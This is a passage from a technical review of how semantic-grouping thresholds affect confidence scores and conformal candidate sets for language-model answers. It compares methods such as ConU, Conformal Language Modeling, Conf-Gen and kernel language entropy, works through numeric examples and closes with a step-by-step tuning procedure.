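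When support is too low for the target coverage, the set includes every group, so its size equals the number of groups, which depends directly on τ. Loosening τ can't increase this size if it only merges groups.

In Azizi's experiments across 30 combinations of models and datasets, 97.7% of the sets in one version of the method contained every sampled group. The share was still 96.3% among questions with more than one group, so the high figure isn't mainly due to questions on which all the samples agreed.

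In one of Azizi's examples, Qwen3-8B had to name the director of three films, including *The Last King of Scotland*. It correctly named Kevin Macdonald in 48 of 50 samples (96%) and named Andy Anderson and Mike Leigh once each, so the candidate set contains all three names. For another question, about the city with a museum of bags and purses, the model answered Antwerp in 72% of samples and Madrid in 28%. That set has only two answers, and both are wrong, because the museum is in Amsterdam. Set size here counts only the different answers the model gave, so a smaller set can still leave out the correct one.

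Replacing the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 with MiniLM barely changed support or the AUROC for detecting unsupported questions, but the candidate sets grew by 11% on TriviaQA, 19% on AmbigQA and 22% on PopQA. Two grouping methods can therefore be about equally good at flagging questions the model can't answer and still produce sets of clearly different sizes.

### Removing duplicates

Some methods select individual responses instead of groups, so the same answer can appear in a set several times. Set size then counts responses rather than distinct answers. Suppose two models each answer a question ten times. Model A's responses fall into groups of nine and one, and model B's into groups of four, three, two and one.

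| Minimum frequency | A: responses kept | A: groups kept | B: responses kept | B: groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Model A is much more consistent than model B, but if we measure the candidate sets by counting responses, they are the same size at the lowest minimum and A's is larger at the others, which makes A look less certain. When we count groups instead, A's set is never larger than B's.

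In *Sample then Identify*, Wang and colleagues compared set sizes with and without duplicate answers, which they identified by two-way entailment. They plotted the results for four open models at several permitted error rates. With duplicates included, the sizes were too sensitive to the error rate to give a clear comparison of the models. Removing the duplicates made the sets smaller, and their sizes then distinguished the models consistently.

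This is good evidence for counting distinct answers, but it doesn't help much in choosing τ. The comparison used Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark, where most duplicates are probably repeats of the same option that almost any equivalence check would find. Open-ended answers would have been a harder test, because the result would depend on which paraphrases the entailment model accepted as equivalent.

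Li and colleagues removed duplicates from finished sets of open-ended answers by merging responses whose similarity was above 0.9. This consistently made the sets smaller, so even at this strict threshold, merging removed answers that differed only in wording.

Unlike grouping before selection, merging after it leaves q̂ unchanged and can't restore an answer that the cutoff has already removed. Suppose the minimum frequency is 0.25 and the correct answer appears in two wordings with frequencies of 0.15 each. Grouping first gives the answer a frequency of 0.30, so it stays in the set. Applying the cutoff first removes both wordings before they can be merged. Merging after selection can also remove a correct answer by treating it as a duplicate of a wrong one, and the original guarantee doesn't cover that loss.

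The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) draws responses one at a time and rejects those that are of low quality or too similar to earlier ones, using calibrated limits for both. On question answering, averaged over the permitted error rates, a baseline that kept the first K responses produced sets more than twice as large as those from two versions of the method that used the model's likelihoods. When the baseline also rejected responses, its sets were about as small as theirs. Rejection therefore accounts for most of the reduction, but these results don't separate the effect of removing similar responses from that of removing low-quality ones.

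### Comparing set sizes between papers

On TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues report an average set size of 2.24 for Mistral 7B with ConU, and Azizi reports 2.27 for the newer Ministral 3 8B. Both papers used a similarity threshold of 0.7. Little else about the two numbers is comparable:

| | ConU | Azizi |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | a model that reads both answers together | cosine between separate embeddings |
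| Samples per question | 10 | 50, from five versions of the question |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Questions without a correct sample | assumed not to occur | included |
| Coverage | 90.8% | 81.1% |

The papers may count different things when they report set size. ConU's reported sizes probably exclude duplicates, although its formula selects individual responses, which would include them. For Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA, the average size is 1.03 and coverage is 92.2%, so the sets with a correct answer contain at most 1.12 items on average. If duplicates counted, the model would almost never have repeated a correct answer in ten attempts, which is implausible for a strong model on trivia questions.

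Azizi says that a comparison with ConU needs the same generated answers, correctness criterion, questions and unit of size. To judge whether two published set sizes are comparable, a reader needs to know:

- the similarity model or entailment test, the value of τ and the grouping algorithm;
- the matching rule, and whether it applies to a group's representative, any member or all members;
- whether size counts groups or responses, and whether the average includes empty sets;
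- the language model, the number of samples and the temperature;
- which questions the researchers left out, and how many of the rest had a correct sample;
- the target coverage, the coverage achieved and the share of sets that contain every group.

Reported set sizes also depend on whether they count the label for unseen answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* leaves out its "everything else" label, so a set with one sampled answer and the label has a size of 1, even though it also covers every answer that wasn't sampled. In a small pilot with Qwen3.5-35B, Azizi reports an average of 2.66 groups per set without the extra label and 3.48 items with it.

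Coverage affects set size even when everything else is the same. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, Azizi's sets averaged 1.82 groups at 81% coverage. When Azizi varied the permitted error rate, the average at 77% coverage was 1.00. The last four percentage points of coverage therefore added 0.82 groups to the average set, about the same as the difference in set size between all-mpnet-base-v2 and the embedding model that merged everything.

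## How can the threshold be chosen, or avoided?

A developer can tune the grouping threshold τ on labelled data, calibrate it together with other settings, or measure how similar the answers are instead of grouping them. Someone still has to decide which answers count as the same, if only to grade them. The options differ mainly in what they optimize, and few come with a guarantee.

### Labelling pairs of answers

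The simplest approach is to have people label pairs of sampled answers as "same" or "different" and pick the τ that reproduces the most labels. Suppose they label 200 pairs, each from a different question, and find that 120 have the same meaning and 80 don't:

| τ | Same-meaning pairs split | Different-meaning pairs merged | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 8 | 84% |
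| 0.7 | 8 | 20 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 44 | 77% |

A threshold of 0.7 has the highest accuracy, but 200 labels are too few to show whether it is more accurate than 0.8. The two thresholds disagree on only 28 pairs, of which 0.7 is correct on 16 and 0.8 on 12. A threshold of 0.7 also merges a quarter of the pairs that differ in meaning, compared with a tenth at 0.8. A developer who considers a false merge twice as bad as a false split should choose 0.8.

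The best τ also depends on which pairs people label. If 90% of the pairs had the same meaning and each threshold kept its error rates, 0.6 would have the highest accuracy, at 93%. Random pairs from a very consistent model would mostly have the same meaning too, but many would be identical strings. Those match at every τ, so pairs with different wordings are more informative for choosing it.

*Conformal Language Modeling* uses this kind of manual validation for its matching rule. The rule accepts a news summary if its word overlap with a reference is at least 0.35, and a single sentence if the overlap is at least 0.4.

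High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee good confidence scores, because some mistakes change the scores much more than others. If six samples are "Sydney" and four are "Canberra", merging the two answers raises the top frequency from 0.6 to 1. Merging two answers that appear once each usually leaves the top frequency unchanged, even though both mistakes count equally, as one wrong pair each.

### Tuning on one set of questions, calibrating on another

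A developer can also choose τ by its effect on the final scores. This requires a fixed matching rule, because loosening the grouping and the grading together can make any model look calibrated. If the aim is a probability, the Brier score is a safer target than the ECE:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the score, so lower is better. In the earlier example with 100 hypothetical questions, the score is 0.27 at the strict threshold, 0.15 at the medium one and 0.50 at the loose one. The ECE was almost the same at the strict and loose thresholds, although the loose one made every answer look certain.

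For candidate sets, the natural choice is the threshold that gives the smallest average set size at the desired coverage. The developer should first rule out thresholds that merge conflicting answers, or the search may settle on one that puts all the answers in a single group.

The conformal cutoff q̂ must then be computed on questions that weren't used to choose τ. The coverage proof assumes that the new question is interchangeable with the calibration questions. Swapping it with one of them leaves the procedure unchanged if τ was fixed beforehand, but could change τ if the developer picked it because it gave small sets on the calibration questions. In that case, the new question's score no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the ranking.

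To estimate how much this could lower coverage, suppose ten thresholds are equally good and their cutoffs vary independently. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the coverage of each cutoff varies around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The threshold with the smallest sets is then one whose cutoff happens to be too strict, and its coverage averages about 85%. With 999 questions, it would average about 88.5%. The real drop is probably smaller, since neighbouring thresholds produce similar groups and their errors are correlated.

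The remedy is to choose τ, the embedding model and the grouping algorithm on one set of questions, freeze them, and compute q̂ on another. This leaves fewer questions for calibration, but that may matter little. When Karimi and colleagues cut the calibration share of their data from 40% to 10%, the average prediction set grew only from 1.11 to 1.14 responses.

### Calibrating the match threshold

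Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply the conformal idea to the matching rule itself. They start from the fact that a wrong answer either fails to match the reference, in which case the evaluation counts it as an error, or matches it by mistake. Therefore

true errors ≤ measured errors + false matches

Raising the match threshold β can only remove false matches. This one-way relationship makes it possible to calibrate β as follows:

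1. Collect n questions with a reference answer and a model answer each, and have people judge whether the two agree.
2. For each β, count the false matches F(β), the pairs that people call different but the rule accepts.
3. Choose the smallest β for which (F(β) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula printed in the paper counts all non-matches, but the argument and the reported figures work only if it counts false matches. On new questions, the expected rate of false matches is then at most α, so the model's true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most α on average.

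The researchers tested this on answers from Google's Gemini Pro, with 100 hand-checked pairs per dataset. On TriviaQA, a rule that accepts an answer if it contains at least half the reference's words made no mistakes, so the bound is (0 + 1) / 101, or about one percentage point. The same rule made 13 mistakes on Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test with longer answers, and a rule using the F1 word-overlap score made 45. The researchers therefore had the language model rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. With a threshold of 7, this method made four mistakes, which gives a bound of about five percentage points.

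Labeling a hundred answers takes little work, but with so few labels the bound can't go below 1/101. The guarantee also limits only how much an evaluation can overstate a model's performance, not how much it can understate it, so a rule that rejected every answer would satisfy the guarantee. Choosing the smallest acceptable β keeps the rule from being stricter than necessary.

The same calculation could set a grouping threshold if people labelled one random pair of samples from each question. That threshold would limit the share of falsely merged pairs, but not the share of questions with a faulty group, because grouping ten samples takes many comparisons.

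Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that a limit on wrong answers can be guaranteed without a good similarity threshold. Their confidence score is the number of samples, out of ten, that are similar enough to the model's default answer. They calibrate the minimum score the model needs to answer, so that the share of all questions answered wrongly stays below a chosen limit on average. This guarantee holds for any similarity threshold fixed in advance, but a poor threshold makes the model abstain more often. On Temporal Sequences, the method abstained less often than one using log-probabilities, and on TriviaQA the two were about equal. Comparing each sample only with the default answer takes ten model calls, while comparing every pair of the eleven responses would take 55.

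### Calibrating several limits at once

*Conformal Language Modeling* calibrates a similarity limit together with two others. The program builds a candidate set one sample at a time:

1. It rejects a new response if its quality score, such as the model's likelihood for it, is below λ₂.
2. It also rejects the response if its similarity to any response already in the set is above λ₁.
3. Otherwise it adds the response, and it stops once a confidence score for the whole set reaches λ₃ or it has drawn 20 samples.

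Here λ₁ does the work of τ. But repeated answers are simply discarded as duplicates, so the method doesn't use sampling frequency.

With ten values for each limit there are 1,000 combinations. Some will look good on the calibration questions by luck, which is why the method uses multiple testing. For each combination, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the permitted rate ε. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few failures if the error rate were exactly ε:

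p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures)

With 100 calibration questions and ε = 0.2, a single combination chosen in advance passes at the 5% level if it fails on at most 13 questions. The simplest correction for 1,000 tests divides the 5% by 1,000, which lowers the limit to five questions.

To avoid such a harsh correction, the researchers use part of the data to find promising combinations and rank them by how likely they are to pass. They then test the combinations in that order on the remaining data, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that fails. An invalid combination can pass only if the first invalid one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. The developer can therefore use any combination that passed, and can pick the one with the smallest sets and fewest wasted samples without splitting the data again.

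This guarantees, with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration data, that coverage is at least 1 − ε. The guarantee still depends on the matching rule. But if the rule used in calibration never accepts a wrong answer, the guarantee also holds for true correctness, no matter how many right answers the rule rejects.

The main drawbacks are that the method needs extra labelled data and may find no combination that passes. On TriviaQA, Kaur and colleagues got no usable result from it at a permitted error rate of 10%, apparently because its search for valid settings failed.

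*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the approach to one setting, λ. For question answering, the method draws answers until the best score so far exceeds λ, then removes duplicates. Calibration picks the smallest λ for which the share of the n calibration questions that are covered is at least (n + 1)/n times the target. On TriviaQA, with the same older LLaMA-13B model and the same likelihood scores as the earlier method, Conf-Gen met its coverage target and produced shorter lists at most target levels. It also needed fewer model calls, because it could stop sampling sooner.

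Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute the improvement to having one setting. They say the older method calibrates each limit separately on its own share of the data, but *Conformal Language Modeling* describes testing whole combinations of limits together. Part of the gain probably comes from a weaker guarantee, because Conf-Gen guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 80% coverage, it can accept a setting that fails on up to 19 questions, while a single test at 95% confidence allows at most 13. Removing duplicates also requires defining a duplicate, which is easy for short trivia answers but again requires an equivalence threshold for longer ones.

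### Letting the threshold adapt

The sequential grouping method of Kaur and colleagues adapts the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The parameter α sets how similar an answer must be to join a group. When there is one group, raising α from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the required similarity from 0.17 to 0.41.

This had little effect on performance, probably because the entailment classifier gives most pairs a probability close to 0 or 1, so few pairs fall between the two thresholds. Cosine similarities between embeddings behave differently. If all the answers to a question had cosines above 0.5 with each other, they would all join the first group at any α in that range. Anyone applying the method to embeddings would have to rescale the similarities, which amounts to choosing τ.

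The new groups raised the AUROC of semantic entropy slightly, from 0.853 to 0.880 on CoQA and from 0.952 to 0.958 on TriviaQA, with GPT-4 as the grader and scores averaged over Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B. For comparison, Kaur and colleagues also tested a score computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of pairwise similarities. It reached 0.878 on CoQA and 0.956 on TriviaQA without forming any groups.

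On TriviaQA, at permitted error rates from 20% to 50%, their candidate sets were smaller than those of *Conformal Language Modeling* and contained a correct answer more often. Their method ranks groups by the likelihood the model assigns to their members, so the results don't show how well it would work with frequencies alone.

Comparing each answer with every earlier one takes 190 comparisons for 20 samples, or 380 classifier runs if each pair is checked in both directions. This still takes much less time than sampling. With Llama 3 8B, Karimi and colleagues found that the method took 4.89 seconds per question, including 4.21 seconds to generate the responses. A single response took 0.86 seconds.

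### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

A grouping threshold turns a small difference in similarity into an all-or-nothing decision. Soft methods let each sample count partly towards another answer instead. In its simplest form, a soft frequency is

f_soft(a) = (1/M) × Σ_i k(a, a_i)

where the function k, called a kernel, falls from 1 for identical answers towards 0 for unrelated ones. If k is 1 for every pair with a similarity of at least τ and 0 for the rest, this is the share of samples that match *a*.

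The choice of kernel can change the top answer. In the Moon example, four samples are "July 1969", two are "1969" and four are "November 1969". If k is the plain similarity (0.82, 0.80 and 0.65 for the three pairs), the soft frequencies are 0.82, 0.85 and 0.82, so "1969" scores highest. If k is the similarity raised to the tenth power, they are 0.43, 0.30 and 0.43, and "July 1969" scores highest by a small margin. The exponent therefore has to be chosen in place of τ. Both sets of values add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities without further calibration.

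Semantic density, a method by Qiu and Miikkulainen, estimates how densely the responses are packed around a given answer. Mbacke and colleagues describe it as a kernel density estimate in embedding space. Such estimates have a bandwidth, the distance over which one response adds to the density around another. With a wide bandwidth, different answers add to each other's density, much as a loose τ groups them together.

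Kernel language entropy, by Nikitin and colleagues, measures the spread of all the responses at once. It puts their pairwise similarities in a matrix, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues μ add up to 1, and computes the von Neumann entropy:

−Σ μ_i log μ_i

Suppose ten samples divide evenly between two answers with a similarity of s. The matrix has two eigenvalues above zero, (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With a Gaussian kernel, s = exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the answers and w is the kernel width. For a distance of 0.5, the width has this effect:

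| Kernel width w | Similarity s | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Hard grouping would give either 0.69 or 0, depending on whether τ separates the answers. The soft score changes smoothly with the width, so a slightly wrong width causes a smaller error than a τ on the wrong side of a jump. But the width still determines how uncertain the model appears.

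Adaptive conformal semantic entropy, the method of Karimi and colleagues, keeps a hard threshold for forming groups and then gives each response partial membership in all of them. It also adjusts the resulting entropy u according to warning signs such as a loosely packed or small main group:

û = λu / (1 + (λ − 1)u), with λ between 1 and 2

For example, λ = 4/3 raises an uncertainty of 0.55 to 0.62. On TriviaQA, the adjustment increased the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88, so most of the benefit comes from these extra signals and not from partial membership. However, if all the responses fall in one group, u is 0 for any λ, so the method can't flag an error that the model repeats every time.

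In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, the adjusted score had an AUROC of 0.872 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.851 for kernel language entropy. On SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarize, the scores were 0.807 and 0.798. A developer without labelled data for tuning τ might accept the 0.01 to 0.02 lower AUROC of kernel language entropy to avoid the hard threshold, especially since a bad τ lowered the adaptive method's AUROC by up to 0.18. The adaptive method's total running time was 6.4 times that of a single response, mostly because of sampling.

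Its conformal rule is also guaranteed only to accept at least a share 1 − α of the correct answers. Karimi and colleagues describe it as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem doesn't establish one. If a model gave 50 right and 50 wrong answers with the same score, the rule could accept all 100 and still satisfy the theorem, even though half of them would be wrong. In their experiment with α at 0.1, only 8.8% of accepted answers were wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a rate that low.

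### Recalibrating the frequencies

A developer can also leave the groups as they are and learn from labelled questions what each frequency means. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × frequency)))

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as frequency rises. Where the data contradict this, it pools neighbouring values, as in this example with 50 questions at each frequency:

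| Top frequency | Accuracy | Isotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression works with less data, but its curve may have the wrong shape. Isotonic regression is more flexible but can overfit a small sample. The logistic curve keeps the order of the scores when b is positive, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because pooling creates ties.

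Recalibration removes part of the threshold problem. If loosening τ raised every top frequency by 0.1 without changing the winning answers, a refitted curve would return the same probabilities as before. But recalibration can't undo changes in which answer wins or in how the questions rank by confidence. A curve applies only to the set-up it was fitted on. Ten samples overstate the top frequency more than 50 do, so even changing the number of samples requires a new fit.

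The evidence comes mostly from related scores. When Mbacke and colleagues rescaled stated confidence with a single parameter, the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, a much larger improvement than on SimpleQA. Their logistic regression and random forest (many decision trees combined) classifiers had ECEs of 0.007 to 0.040 across all 12 combinations of GPT-4.1 models and datasets. The added computation was negligible once the model had generated its 21 responses per question, but each dataset had between 4,326 and 10,000 labelled questions.

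Karimi and colleagues applied isotonic regression to ordinary semantic entropy as a baseline and reported ECEs of 0.14 to 0.17. These are surprisingly high for a score fitted to observed error rates. The ECE also varies with the permitted error rate, which shouldn't affect an ordinary ECE, so they may have measured it after the model abstained on some questions.

### A procedure for practitioners

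1. Fix the matching rule. Check at least 100 model answers against their references by hand, and choose a rule with few false matches.
2. Label about 200 pairs of differently worded samples. Discard any τ that often merges conflicting answers, and keep three or four candidates.
3. Choose among the candidates on a set of tuning questions, according to the aim:
   - For a probability, recalibrate the frequencies at each τ and take the one with the lowest Brier score on questions left out of the fit. Then fit the final curve on fresh questions, with logistic regression if there are only a few hundred.
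   - For a ranking, take the τ with the highest AUROC. Recalibration isn't necessary. If there are too few labels to compare thresholds, use a soft score such as kernel language entropy.
   - For a candidate set, take the τ with the smallest sets at the target coverage, then compute q̂ on fresh questions. If too many of them have no correct sample, accept a higher error rate or let the system abstain.
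4. Measure the result on questions that played no part in the earlier steps. After a change of language model, temperature, number of samples or embedding model, return to step 2.
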